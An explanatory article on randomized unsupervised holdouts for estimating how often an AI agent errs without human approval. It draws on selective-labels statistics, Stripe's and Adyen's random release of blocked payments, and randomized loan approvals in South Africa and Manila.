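# Randomized unsupervised holdouts for measuring AI agent error before full rollout

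## Why approved work does not show how an agent does alone

A randomized unsupervised holdout is a test in which an organisation lets an AI agent act without human approval on a small, randomly chosen share of low-stakes cases, and counts the errors. "Unsupervised" here means that nobody approves an action before it takes effect, and is unrelated to unsupervised learning, which trains models on unlabelled data. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that produces text and also takes actions, such as looking up an order, sending money or closing an account. Many organisations that use agents have a person approve these actions first. Approval takes time and adds to the wage bill, so they would like to know how the agent would do alone, but they cannot tell from the records they already have.

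An online shop might use an agent to answer refund requests. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent checks the order against the shop's policy and proposes a $35 refund. In approval mode, a member of staff approves, edits or rejects the proposal before any money moves. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) places this arrangement in the middle of a five-step scale of autonomy, where the agent carries out a multi-step task but a person approves every material action. In the holdout, the shop's software randomly selects a few requests for the agent to pay or refuse on its own.

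### What an approval log records

Suppose staff review 100 of an agent's proposals. They edit or reject 8 and let 1 faulty refund through, so the log contains 1 error in 100 cases. If all 8 proposals had real faults, the agent would have made 9 errors working alone. But staff also edit or reject proposals out of habit, or because they read the policy more strictly than intended. If 3 of the 8 had no fault, the agent would have made 6 errors alone, and if none of the 8 did, it would have made 1. The same log is therefore compatible with any unsupervised error rate from 1% to 9%.

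Let *e* be the agent's own error rate, *q* the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of its sound proposals that they change anyway. The log gives the rate of changes, *qe* + *f*(1 − *e*), and the rate of agent errors that slip through, (1 − *q*)*e*. Two equations are not enough to solve for three unknowns, and a longer log would only measure the same two rates more precisely.

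Practitioners often judge an agent by its approval log anyway. In *When Should a DevOps Agent Act Without Human Approval*, Bala Priya C (2026) gives a rule of thumb for agents that run computer systems, which is that an action is ready for more autonomy when people approve it without changes about 95% of the time. The article also recommends tracking how often the outcome is correct and keeps irreversible actions under approval by default, but the threshold is based on approvals. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which reviews the evidence for such practices, describes the figure as "stated, not measured". AWS, Amazon's cloud computing arm, uses a similar signal in the scoring scheme in *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*. The rate at which operators reject proposals caps the agent's safety score, so a 30% rejection rate limits the score to 70 out of 100. Agents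 with high overall scores move to a tier where the only check is an audit afterwards.

Any such rule is weak because a high approval rate can come from a good agent or from a tired reviewer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of the prompts asking permission for a single action but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one permission prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The exact figures may not carry over to a refund desk, because the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose and Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces such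 prompts. The results are still a reason not to treat approval as evidence that an agent's actions are safe.

In the refund example, an agent that errs on 9 of every 100 proposals fails the 95% rule if reviewers catch 8 of the 9 errors and change nothing else, because only 92% of its proposals go through unchanged. At the 13.6% catch rate, about 99% go through unchanged and the same agent passes. Hsu and colleagues therefore treat signs of reflexive acceptance in an approval log as grounds for rejecting the claim that a person is supervising the agent. AWS mixes synthetic cases with known right answers into live traffic, which tests the agent independently of its reviewers, but only on cases that somebody thought to invent.

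The 8 changed proposals are also the ones the shop learns least about. Nobody carried them out as the agent proposed, so the shop can't see whether the customers would have kept the money dishonestly, disputed the decision or come back satisfied. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Labels are selective when an outcome is recorded only if an earlier decision let the case through. In their example, a court finds out whether a defendant would skip the hearing only if the judge grants release. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, says he encountered this problem as a graduate student consulting for a microlender. Repayment data showed whether the model was right to be stricter than the loan officers, but there was no such data for loans that the model would have made and an officer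 had refused. Reviewers stop the proposals that look wrong to them, so the missing outcomes are probably worse than the recorded ones, by an amount that can't be determined from the records.

### The quantity that a holdout estimates

For each refund request *i*, let Yᵢ(1) equal 1 if the agent would err on it when acting alone, and 0 otherwise. Define Yᵢ(0) the same way for approval mode. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Both are well defined before anyone handles the request, but the shop handles each request in only one mode, so it sees only one of the two outcomes.

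A stratum is a group of cases that the shop defines in advance by recorded features, for instance requests under $50 for clothing that the customer has already sent back. For stratum *s* the target is

θ(s) = E[Y(1) | S = s],

the average of Y(1) over every request in the stratum, including those on which a reviewer would have stepped in. The log cannot supply this average. Among the 92 proposals that went through unchanged in the example there was 1 error, a rate of 1.1%, but that is the average of Y(1) over requests that a reviewer had already judged harmless.

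Now let chance decide. The shop sends each eligible request to the agent alone with a fixed probability *p*, the assignment probability, and writes Z = 1 when it does. Then

E[Y | Z = 1, S = s] = E[Y(1) | Z = 1, S = s] = E[Y(1) | S = s].

The first equality holds because the outcome the shop records for a holdout request is Y(1). The second holds because requests are drawn at random, regardless of difficulty, so the drawn requests have the same expected error rate as the rest of the stratum. The simple average of errors in the holdout is therefore an unbiased estimate of θ(s), and it requires no model of the reviewers and no guess about *q* or *f*. The estimate can still be imprecise. For example, 18 errors in 200 holdout cases give an estimate of 9%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 13%.

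The argument holds only under several conditions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) set out most of them for a closely related experiment that randomizes whether a judge sees an algorithm's recommendation. They note that researchers could add an arm in which the AI decides alone, and a holdout is such an arm.

The shop has to decide which requests are eligible before the draw, using features it already has on file. If a supervisor can remove awkward requests after learning that they were assigned to the agent, the average describes only the requests that nobody found awkward. The assignment probability *p* has to be known and above zero in every stratum the shop wants to draw conclusions about, because a stratum with *p* = 0 provides no evidence. Where *p* differs between strata, an overall average has to weight each sampled case by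 1/*p*, which is called inverse probability weighting.

The draw must also happen before anyone sees the agent's proposal, because a reviewer who looks first and passes only the proposals that look clean to the agent will reproduce the bias of the log. Cases that staff later take back from the agent stay in the count.

Outcomes must be measured the same way in both arms. If a shop has a specialist check every unsupervised refund, but learns of errors in approved refunds only when customers complain, it will find the agent worse than its reviewers even if the two are equal. Ben-Michael and colleagues also require that the arrested person not know whether the judge saw a recommendation, since knowing could directly change that person's behaviour. The requirement is weaker for refunds. Customers who learn that a machine decided alone may complain more readily, but this doesn't bias the estimate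 as long as the shop would tell customers the same thing after a full rollout.

Finally, the handling of one case must not affect the outcome of another. In the bail study, the researchers kept only first arrests so that a judge's earlier encounter with a defendant could not affect the data. With a refund agent, a customer who finds that it pays without question may file more requests or tell others on a forum. Randomly selecting customers instead of requests deals with the repeat requests, but not with the effect of the forum post.

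### Shadow mode, canary releases, A/B tests and audits

Software teams already have several ways to test a new system on live traffic, and these are easily mistaken for holdouts. One is shadow mode, in which the system receives copies of live requests but its outputs are never acted on. *Shadow Mode for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a shadow phase for agents, with every side effect suppressed, and *Shadow Mode and Canary Deployment for ML Models* says a shadow system must never write to production databases. Running two systems roughly doubles the computing bill during the test, according to tianpan.co's *Releasing AI Features Without Breaking Production* (2026). The team gets a proposal for every request at no risk to anyone and can measure how often the agent and the staff disagree, but it cannot see what would have happened if the agent's proposals had been carried out.

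In a canary release, the team routes a small share of real users' traffic to the new version, 1% or sometimes as little as 0.1% according to tianpan.co, and watches for trouble before widening it. The share doesn't have to be random. It might consist of the shop's own employees or of customers in one small country. A week without trouble in that group is a good sign that nothing has broken, but it doesn't give an error rate for anyone else. A canary release can also leave human approval in place. If the team picks the share at random, removes approval and counts every error, the canary release is a randomized unsupervised holdout.

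An A/B test compares two versions of an agent. AWS's *A/B testing* describes a service in which a gateway randomly splits live sessions between the versions, keeps each session on the version it was first assigned, scores both versions with the same evaluators, and reports whether the difference is statistically significant. If staff approve the actions of both versions, the test ranks two human-and-agent teams and does not show how either agent would perform alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove a similar result for judges who receive advice from an algorithm. Their experiment determines exactly how much the advice changes the judges' misclassification rate, but it cannot determine the rate itself, with or without the advice.

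In a random audit, people review a random sample of actions that have already taken effect, whereas a holdout randomly selects which cases the agent handles alone. An audit of approved refunds measures the error rate of the agent and its reviewers together, which is 1% in the example. An audit of an agent that already works alone measures the agent's own error rate, but by then every customer is exposed to its errors. Audits and holdouts work well together because someone has to review the holdout cases to find the errors, though the accuracy of that review depends on the auditors.

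### Whether any customer needs to be exposed

The shop already has the agent's proposals for all 100 requests, including the 8 that were changed. Experienced staff could grade them carefully and use the grades to calculate the agent's error rate. The shop might then not need to let the agent make mistakes on paying customers to measure that rate.

Reviewers can catch many errors by grading an agent's proposals in shadow mode, where the agent doesn't act on them. The record shows whether the agent named the correct sum or proposed refunding an item outside the 30-day window, and a shop that cares only about such errors doesn't need to let the agent act unsupervised. But grading can't measure errors that depend on what happens next. A reviewer can't tell from the file whether a customer who promised to send back a coat would have sent it, or whether a refusal that was correct under the policy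 would have led to a dispute with the card company. Refund requests also tend to be conversations. When a reviewer corrects the agent's second message, the third starts from a position the agent would not have reached by itself, and the log doesn't show how the conversation would have gone without the correction.

Some fields can get round this by running the task again. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) starts from the same gap, that an organisation observes only the workflow it runs, and asks which tasks to replay with the agent alone and which with a human alone when the budget for replays is limited. Replaying tasks suits programming, where a task can be stored unchanged in a repository. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) uses benchmarks, including simulated retail tasks, and randomises interventions such as a review of the agent's next action. In the simulation, researchers can also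 run each rule for intervening many times and average the results, which they can't do with a live customer, who answers only once. Testing on simulated customers is a sensible first step and harms nobody, but the designers' assumptions determine how dishonest or patient those customers are.

This limits the holdout to errors that show only in their consequences, in cases where the errors are minor and reversible enough that a few more are tolerable. In other cases, an organisation has to rely on its logs, and statisticians have done a good deal of work on what can be learned from them.

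### What logs alone can establish

The most cautious method is to conclude only what the data establish. Ben-Michael and colleagues used it in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or imposes cash bail. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment recommends one or the other, and the judge sees the recommendation in a random subset of hearings. Because the algorithm never decides alone, the researchers can't determine its error rate. They can, however, bound the difference between its error rate and the judges' by assuming first the worst and then the best about every unobserved outcome.

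The width of the bounds depends on how many people received cash bail from the judge but would have received a signature bond from the algorithm. In D'Amour's simplified version, with a single group of decision-makers and no further data on the cases, the width is (1 + ℓ) times the share of all cases in that group, where ℓ is the weight given to a needless cash bail relative to a mistaken release. Both errors enter the formula because, in each of these cases, either the algorithm could be wrong and the judge right, or the reverse. Among judges who did not see the recommendation, the share was 9.4%, so if both errors are weighted equally, the formula gives a range almost 19 percentage points wide. The actual analysis pools both arms of the trial and gets narrower bounds. They were tight enough to establish that the algorithm alone would misclassify significantly more people than the judges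 did, both on failure to appear in court and on new violent crime. Bounds can show which of two systems is better without giving the error rate of either, and they may be all that a company needs when reviewers seldom disagree with the agent.

The range of 1% to 9% for the refund agent is a bound of the same kind, and it is as wide as the share of proposals that staff changed. Narrowing it requires an assumption. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) describes a method in which the analyst sets a limit on how far the unseen cases may differ from seen cases with the same recorded features, then computes the resulting range. In the refund log, the visible error rate is 1.1%. If the rate among changed proposals is at most 50 percentage points higher, the agent's overall error rate is at most about 5%. The log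 contains no evidence for choosing 50 points over 30 or 90. The paper applies the method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored possible differences between seen and unseen cases would have found the bank's benchmark credit score more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. The paper reports how large those differences would have to be for that gap to vanish, and leaves readers to judge whether they are plausible.

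Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that a stronger assumption, that outcomes are missing at random, gives a single number. This means that among cases with the same recorded features, those with a recorded outcome are no different from those without. For a refund desk, it means that reviewers can't spot bad proposals using anything beyond what the database contains, which is doubtful if the shop employs them for their judgment. The method also needs every kind of case to have some chance of being approved. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that this fails wherever people always decide the same way. If staff reject every refund to a gift card, reweighting the approved refunds can't supply the missing outcomes for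 gift card refunds.

Differences between reviewers can also help estimate the agent's error rate, and Lakkaraju and colleagues built their original method on them. A case that a strict reviewer stops might have gone to a lenient one, who would have let it through and revealed its outcome. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) shows that this requires cases to be assigned as if at random, reviewers to really differ, and the choice of reviewer to affect what the shop observes only through the decision. For example, the refund log could come from two reviewers with equal workloads. The strict one changes 12 proposals in 100 and misses no errors, while the lenient one changes 4 and misses 2. Their combined log is the same as before, with 8 changes and 1 missed error per 100. But the lenient reviewer's cases put the agent's error rate between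 2% and 6%, and if the two sets of cases are large and alike, that range also holds for the strict reviewer's cases. This is half as wide as the original range of 1% to 9%, and narrowing it puts no customer at risk.

To get from there to a single figure, Chen and colleagues need a further assumption, which they call overly strong. Roughly, the extra cases that a lenient reviewer lets through must be no more error-prone, in ways the database does not capture, than cases in general. In the example, the lenient reviewer passes 8 more proposals per 100 and lets through 2 more errors, so their formula gives the agent an error rate of 2 in 8, or 25%, which is impossible because the same data cap the rate at 6%. The assumption fails because the strict reviewer is good at the job and stops proposals that are worse than average. With other numbers, the formula could give a believable figure that was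 just as wrong.

The last approach substitutes expert judgement for the missing outcome. In the 2018 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues used 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They modelled the call workers' decisions and proposed treating the workers' consistent refusal as the true answer wherever the model gives a case less than a 5% chance of investigation. This made no difference to overall performance on the real data, because workers were rarely that predictable when they turned a call away. It helped a good deal on partly artificial data built so that the workers were right. The method assumes that consistent people are correct, and De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues concede in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) that observed data alone cannot validate this, because shared bias produces agreement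 just as shared knowledge does. Refund staff who all learned the job from the same supervisor will reject the same proposals, and may all be wrong about them. To check, the shop would have to pay some of those refunds and see what the customers do.

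## Stripe's random release of blocked card payments

Payment companies faced the same problem years before there were AI agents to supervise. Some dealt with it by letting through a few payments that their fraud software had marked for blocking, then waiting to see which were fraudulent.

In a typical card fraud, a thief uses a stolen card number to order a television. Weeks later the cardholder notices the charge and disputes it, and the shop has to return the money even though it has already shipped the television. Stripe, which processes online payments for other businesses, trains a machine learning model to predict such disputes and blocks the payments that score highest. In the 2015 talk *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Michael Manapat of Stripe pointed out that a blocked payment can never be disputed, so nobody learns whether the buyer was a thief or a genuine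 customer. This is another case of the selective labels problem, in which a model's decisions determine which outcomes are observed.

Blocking payments also makes the data worse for training the next model. Manapat, in a 2018 talk also titled *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, gives the example of a company that trains a fraud model at the end of 2013, deploys it, and trains another a year later with the same features and algorithm. The second model is much worse because the first blocked much of the fraud that the second needed to learn from. Fraudsters also change their methods, but Manapat says this doesn't explain so large a drop. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, Leela Senthil Nathan of Stripe says new models "forget" how to detect the kinds of fraud missing from their data.

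### Lifting the block instead of the human check

Manapat's remedy is to release a small random share of the payments that the model would block. This overrides the model's own decision, whereas an agent holdout removes a human check on the agent, and here there may be no human reviewer at all. The mathematics is the same, except that Yᵢ now equals 1 if payment *i* would end in a fraud dispute if allowed, and Zᵢ equals 1 if the company releases it.

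However, a released payment does damage when the fraud model was right to block it, so a more accurate model makes the test more harmful because more of the released payments are fraudulent. A holdout for a refund agent becomes less harmful as the agent improves, since the damage comes from the agent's mistakes.

### Precision and recall from a 5% release

Manapat illustrates the method with invented figures for 1,000,000 charges. Every charge that scores above 50 is blocked, but each blocked charge has a 5% chance of being released.

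| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Charges | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Let through | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Legitimate, among those let through | 890,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent, among those let through | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Estimated fraud in the whole group | 10,000 | 80,000 |

Precision is the share of blocked charges that are fraudulent. Since the 5,000 released charges are a random sample of the blocked ones, the estimated precision is 4,000/5,000, or 80%.

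Recall is the share of all fraud that the model catches. Each released charge had a 1 in 20 chance of release, so each released fraud is weighted to represent 20 frauds among the charges that scored above 50, and 4,000 × 20 = 80,000. Adding the 10,000 frauds that scored below 50 gives 90,000, so recall is 80,000/90,000, or 89%. The model would have this recall if the company blocked every charge above 50. During the test, the company stops only 76,000 frauds, or 84%, because it deliberately releases 4,000.

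The same figures also give two different "false positive rates". The estimated 20,000 wrongly blocked charges are 20% of the blocked charges but only 2.2% of the legitimate ones. Sift's *Are you auto blocking good customers*, a guide from a seller of fraud software, uses the term for the share of blocked orders that are legitimate. Stripe instead publishes the share of legitimate payments that are blocked, which it gives as 0.1% in *How we built it* and under 0.05% in *Optimizing payments at scale*. Neither page explains how Stripe measures it.

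Fraud is also far rarer in practice than in the example. In *How we built it*, Stripe estimates it at about 1 payment in 1,000. At that rate, a million payments would contain about 1,000 frauds. A model that caught 80% of them and wrongly blocked 0.1% of legitimate payments would block about 1,800 payments, and a 5% release would let through only about 90 of them. The estimated precision would be about 44%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 34% to 55%. A company that handles billions of payments can get a much narrower interval without releasing a larger share, but a single shop usually can't.

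The results also take time, because cardholders can take weeks or months to notice a charge. Manapat therefore leaves about 60 days between the last payments in the data and the analysis. Even then, "legitimate" only means that nobody has disputed the payment. Some released payments produce no outcome, because the card's issuing bank can still decline them.

### The weighted estimate and its variance

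A flat 5% rate gives every blocked payment the same chance of release, though the model's predictions are much more certain for some than for others. Manapat therefore recommends a release probability that falls as the score rises. The company releases many payments at a score of 51, fewer at 60 and almost none at 100, perhaps 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. He imagines a risk team that deliberately allows $10,000 of fraud a month and would rather spend it on payments near the threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain, than on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent.

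Once the probabilities differ, each payment needs its own weight. If payment *i* has release probability pᵢ, the estimated number of frauds is

F̂ = Σ ZᵢYᵢ / pᵢ.

This is inverse probability weighting. The estimate is unbiased because Zᵢ equals 1 with probability pᵢ, so on average each fraud contributes pᵢ × 1/pᵢ = 1. If the company makes a separate random draw for each payment, the variance is

Var(F̂) = Σ Yᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ,

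where the sum runs over all payments, released or not. A payment that the company always allows has pᵢ = 1 and adds nothing. A fraud with pᵢ = 0.05 adds 19, one with pᵢ = 0.01 adds 99, and one with pᵢ = 0.0001 adds 9,999. In the example with a million charges, the variance is 80,000 × 19 = 1,520,000, which gives a standard error of about 1,230 frauds. The 95% interval for recall then runs only from 88.6% to 89.2%.

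Very small release probabilities can make the estimate unreliable in smaller samples. Suppose a company blocks 100 payments that score just above the threshold, 40 of them fraudulent, and releases each with probability 0.5. It also blocks one fraudulent payment with a score of 99, which it releases with probability 0.01, so the true number of frauds is 41. In 99 runs out of 100, the high-scoring payment stays blocked and the estimate is around 40. In the remaining run, the payment is released and counted as 100 frauds, which raises the estimate to around 140. The average over many runs is still 41, but this one payment contributes 99 of the estimate's total variance of 139, or 71%.

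The company would probably not anticipate this, because it knows Yᵢ only for the payments it let through and has to estimate the variance from those, as Σ ZᵢYᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ². In the 99 runs without the high-scoring payment, the estimate is about 40, which gives a standard error of 6.3, while the true standard error is 11.8. Manapat computes error bars by bootstrapping, which means randomly drawing rows from the data with replacement, recalculating precision and recall, and repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. Bootstrapping would also underestimate the error in those runs, because it can't draw a row that isn't in the data.

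Stripe's precision and recall estimates fluctuated when it tracked them over a rolling 90-day window. Manapat traced the jumps to single payments with very large weights, up to 10,000 in his illustration, that entered the window and dropped out 90 days later. The company can avoid this by setting a minimum probability of release. It can also cap the weights, which steadies the estimate but biases it downward, or exclude the highest-scoring payments from the test and make no claims about them.

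### How steeply the probability should fall

Harm grows in proportion to the number of payments released, but the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of that number. If each released fraud costs $50, a $10,000 budget covers 200 of them. At 80% precision, that allows 250 releases and gives an estimate accurate to within about 5 percentage points. The 5,000 releases in the example would cost $200,000 and narrow the margin to about 1 point. A company that only wants to know whether precision is closer to 80% or 60% doesn't need to spend the extra $190,000.

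For a given budget, the best curve depends on what the company wants to count. Suppose a fraction *r* of payments at some score are fraudulent and every released fraud costs the same. The release probability that minimises the variance of the weighted count of wrongly blocked customers is then proportional to √((1 − *r*)/*r*). The company should therefore release half as large a share of payments at a score where 80% are fraudulent as at one where 50% are, and a tenth as large a share where 99% are. This supports Manapat's falling curve, but not a very steep one. At one point he mentions releasing 5% at a score of 50 and 0.01% at a score of 100, a 500-fold drop. If half of the payments at a score of 50 are fraudulent, that drop would be right only if about 1 in 250,000 of the payments at a score of 100 were legitimate.

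Estimating recall requires a weighted count of all fraud, and the best curve for that count is flat. Doubling *r* doubles both the expected loss from releasing a payment and the amount that payment adds to the variance, so the two effects cancel out. A steep curve therefore saves money partly by making the recall estimate less certain. It may still be the right choice for a company that cares mainly about wrongly blocked customers or about data near the threshold. Manapat says the real curve is much flatter than the one on his slide.

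### Recording the draw and choosing what to draw

For every payment, Manapat's system logs the original score, the release probability, the action the model would have taken and the action the company took. The system has to store the probability at the time of the random draw because the curve that sets it may change later. A payment released with probability 0.2 counts 5 times. If the company later lowers the probability for that score to 0.05 and an analyst uses the new value, the same payment wrongly counts 20 times.

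The log also separates random releases from payments that went through for other reasons. Stripe lets a business put a customer on an allow list, which stops later blocks on that card or email address. A payment allowed this way can have a high score and an outcome, like a random release, but it went through because the business trusted the buyer. Weighting it as a random release would make the model look too strict.

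The formulas also assume that payments are independent, and Manapat concedes that individual card payments probably aren't. A thief whose card is declined may try again, perhaps ten times in a row. If the company makes a fresh draw at 5% on every attempt, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The test then lets through eight times as many of these purchases as intended, and because each success is weighted by 20, the average purchase is counted about eight times. Manapat proposes making one draw for the whole checkout session and either allowing or blocking every attempt in it. At a refund desk, making one draw per customer instead of one per request solves the same problem.

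### Using the released payments again

Manapat also includes released payments in the next model's training data and leaves out blocked ones. The weights are the same, so a payment released with 5% probability counts 20 times and an ordinary allowed payment counts once. The weighted data resemble the payments the company would have seen without any blocking, so the new model can learn from fraud that the old one would have blocked. Validation data need the same weights.

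The company can also test new rules on the old data. Manapat demonstrates this with four allowed payments. Two scored below 50 and count once each: a legitimate payment with a score of 10 and a fraud with a score of 45. Two scored above 50 and went through by chance: a legitimate payment that counts 4 times and a fraud, with a score of 65, that counts 5 times. Blocking above 50 gives a precision of 5/9 and a recall of 5/6. Raising the threshold to 62 lets the legitimate payment through, so precision rises to 100% while recall stays at 5/6. Lowering it to 40 catches all the fraud at a precision of 6/10. Four payments are too few to set a real threshold, but with millions of them a company can compare any number of rules or models without a new experiment, whereas an A/B test compares only the versions it ran. However, a model picked as the best of hundreds on one set of data will look better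 on that data than it really is.

Such reuse works well for payments because every fraud model chooses between the same few actions, and the outcome of a payment that goes through doesn't depend on which model allowed it. An AI agent that answers customers has many more options. If a new version of a refund agent would write a different reply from the one the customer received, the old holdout doesn't show how the customer would have responded to the new reply. The company can reuse the cases in which both versions would do the same thing, such as refunding the full amount with the same message, but it needs a new holdout for the rest.

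### Who paid for the released fraud

The businesses that use Stripe normally bear most of the loss from fraud, although Manapat's imaginary $10,000 budget makes fraud deliberately let through sound like an expense of the company running the test. When a cardholder disputes a payment, Manapat explains, the money comes back from the business that made the sale. That business has usually already handed over the goods. Stripe's current documentation, *Transaction risk prevention*, states that businesses are "ultimately responsible" for the payments they accept, including fraudulent ones. They also pay a fee for each dispute, and card networks can impose escalating penalties on a business with too many. Stripe's *Chargeback Protection Terms* do cover businesses enrolled in a separate product against the cost of certain fraudulent payments. Manapat doesn't say in either talk whether Stripe compensated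 businesses for fraud it had released on purpose.

In the example, 1,000 of the 5,000 released payments are genuine sales that businesses would otherwise have lost, and all of Stripe's clients benefit from a better model. But the test costs some businesses more than others. ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*, a newsletter article based on Stripe's public accounts, describes a food delivery company for which one fraud wipes out the profit on nearly 19 good orders. If four out of five released payments are fraudulent, that company loses heavily on the test, while a software company with high margins might break even.

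*Transaction risk prevention* tells businesses that Stripe modifies the reported risk score for "a small subset of payments" to measure its models and gather data for new ones. By default, Stripe blocks payments with a score of 75 or above, so lowering a score from 80 to 70 would presumably let the payment through, much as Manapat described. Stripe doesn't say outright that it releases blocked payments this way. The page doesn't describe any label that would show businesses which scores Stripe has changed, and the only opt-out it mentions is from Radar, Stripe's fraud system, as a whole.

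Stripe says little about the practice in its other recent accounts. *Optimizing payments at scale* explains that Stripe often chooses a milder response than a block, such as a puzzle to filter out bots or an identity check by the cardholder's bank, by estimating which option is most profitable. It also says that Stripe runs experiments continuously, but doesn't mention random releases. *Payment fraud detection* suggests that businesses judge their own false positives from declined-payment data and customer service reports. These can reveal some mistakes, but people who complain about a declined card aren't a random sample of people whose cards were declined.

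The Dutch payment company Adyen is more open than Stripe about this practice. Adyen's *Control traffic* says the company lets through a very small, randomly selected percentage of all transactions, regardless of what its fraud system concludes. These payments are labeled, and businesses can filter for them. Adyen's *Why was a payment allowed by Control Traffic?* says that this sometimes lets fraud through, but that the share is too small to cause a business significant problems.

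Adyen also restricts which payments can enter the test. It excludes payments of €2,000 or more, payments from high-risk countries, payments refused several times in a row, and payments that match a business's own block or trust lists. The €2,000 limit caps the loss from any one release, and the rule about repeated refusals keeps out at least some of the thieves who try the same card repeatedly. But the limit also means Adyen can't use control traffic to measure whether its fraud rules wrongly block most genuine purchases above that amount, such as a €3,000 watch.

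Businesses can't send control traffic to manual review either. A reviewer who cancelled suspicious payments would bias the result, just as a supervisor would by removing awkward requests from a holdout. But the ban also removes a safeguard, and the business bears the risk.

The idea is older than Manapat's talks. *Software and Methods for Risk and Fraud Mitigation*, a 2012 patent application, describes a control group of transactions for testing fraud rules. Adyen calls the practice an industry standard. Sift advises online shops to let through 1% of the orders they would normally block. Sardine, another fraud software firm, describes exempting a random 1% of all traffic from every rule, model and review. It admits that everyone is slightly uncomfortable with the method. These vendors have an interest in presenting the practice as normal, and none of their pages shows how many companies use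 it.

A business that runs the test on its own sales avoids part of the difficulty. Deliveroo's *3DS rule experimentation and optimization* (2023) describes experiments the food delivery company ran in late 2022 on its rules for when a customer must pass 3D Secure, an extra identity check by the card's issuer. For each rule it tested, Deliveroo split its users into two groups and exempted one from the rule. It began with the rules that affected the most payments, to get results quickly. Deliveroo chose to run the test and, as the seller, stood to lose money on any fraud that got through. But nobody had asked for the consent of cardholders whose stolen numbers were used, and they still had to notice and dispute the charges.

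## Random approval of borderline loan applicants in South Africa and Manila

A company that handles billions of payments can absorb the losses from releasing a few payments from almost every part of its blocked traffic. A small lender decides on a few thousand applications a year and loses money on each bad loan, so it has to be more selective about which applications it decides at random. In two field experiments that did not involve AI agents, the economists Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman worked with lenders in this position, one in South Africa and one in Manila.

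### A second look at rejected applicants in South Africa

The South African lender made four-month cash loans to working people who could not borrow from a bank. It charged 11.75% a month on the original sum, or about 200% a year. The median loan in the experiment was $127, or 40% of the median borrower's gross monthly income. Branch staff turned down about half of new applicants. Senior managers suspected that this was too strict, but they had no repayment records for people the branches had refused. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) describes the test that eight branches ran for two months in late 2004.

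Loan officers assessed about 3,000 first-time applicants in the usual way and approved 1,405. They labelled 705 of the rejected applicants "egregious" because of very poor credit records, heavy debts, suspected fraud or legal problems, and the other 787 "marginal". The officer entered each rejected applicant's details into a program, which displayed a message to approve or reject. Egregious applicants had no chance of approval, while marginal applicants had a 50% chance with a better credit score and a 25% chance with a worse one. The program selected 325 marginal applicants for approval and left 462 rejected.

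The branch manager still made the final decision, and only 172 of the 325 applicants the program approved (53%) received a loan. The lender had told staff to follow the program, but part of their pay still depended on how well loans performed during the test. Staff were much more willing to follow a rejection, and only 7 of the 462 rejected applicants received a loan.

By May 2005, borrowers had repaid 71.5% of the marginal loans in full, compared with 76.4% of the ordinary first loans. After allowing for staff time, Karlan and Zinman estimate a profit of about $32 on each marginal loan and $45 on each ordinary one. They call these estimates speculative, and the difference could be due to chance. The lender's managers considered $32 more than enough profit. Among applicants with low credit scores, the loans that officers had first rejected earned slightly more than those they had approved,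 though this could also be due to chance. The lender joined a larger banking group before it could change its policy.

### Preset chances in Manila

First Macro Bank, a rural bank on the outskirts of Manila, used a formula instead of its officers' judgement to decide which applicants were borderline. Its customers ran small businesses such as corner shops and food stalls, and typically borrowed about $220 for three months at roughly 60% annual interest. The bank scored each applicant from 0 to 100 on the business, the household's finances and other characteristics (Karlan and Zinman, 2010, *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*). The software rejected everyone who scored below 31 and approved everyone who scored above 59. It approved the rest at random, with a probability of 60% for scores of 31 to 45 and 85% for scores of 46 to 59.

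Between February 2006 and November 2007, the software scored 2,158 applicants. It automatically rejected 166 and approved 391, which left 1,601 (74%) in the middle band. Neither the officers nor the applicants saw the scores or knew that chance affected the decisions.

| Group | Chance of approval | Applicants | Selected for approval | Received a loan, of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, better scores | 50% | 607 | 280 | 144 (51%) |
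| South Africa, worse scores | 25% | 180 | 45 | 28 (62%) |
| Manila, scores 46–59 | 85% | 1,345 | 1,131 | 840 (74%) |
| Manila, scores 31–45 | 60% | 256 | 141 | 81 (57%) |

In Manila, 72% of the applicants selected for approval received a loan, as did 5 of the 329 selected for rejection. The other 28% of those selected for approval went without a loan for different reasons than in South Africa. Some changed their minds or could not find a co-borrower. In other cases an officer visited the home or shop and corrected errors in the application, and the software then changed its decision. Karlan and Zinman think it unlikely that officers simply blocked loans.

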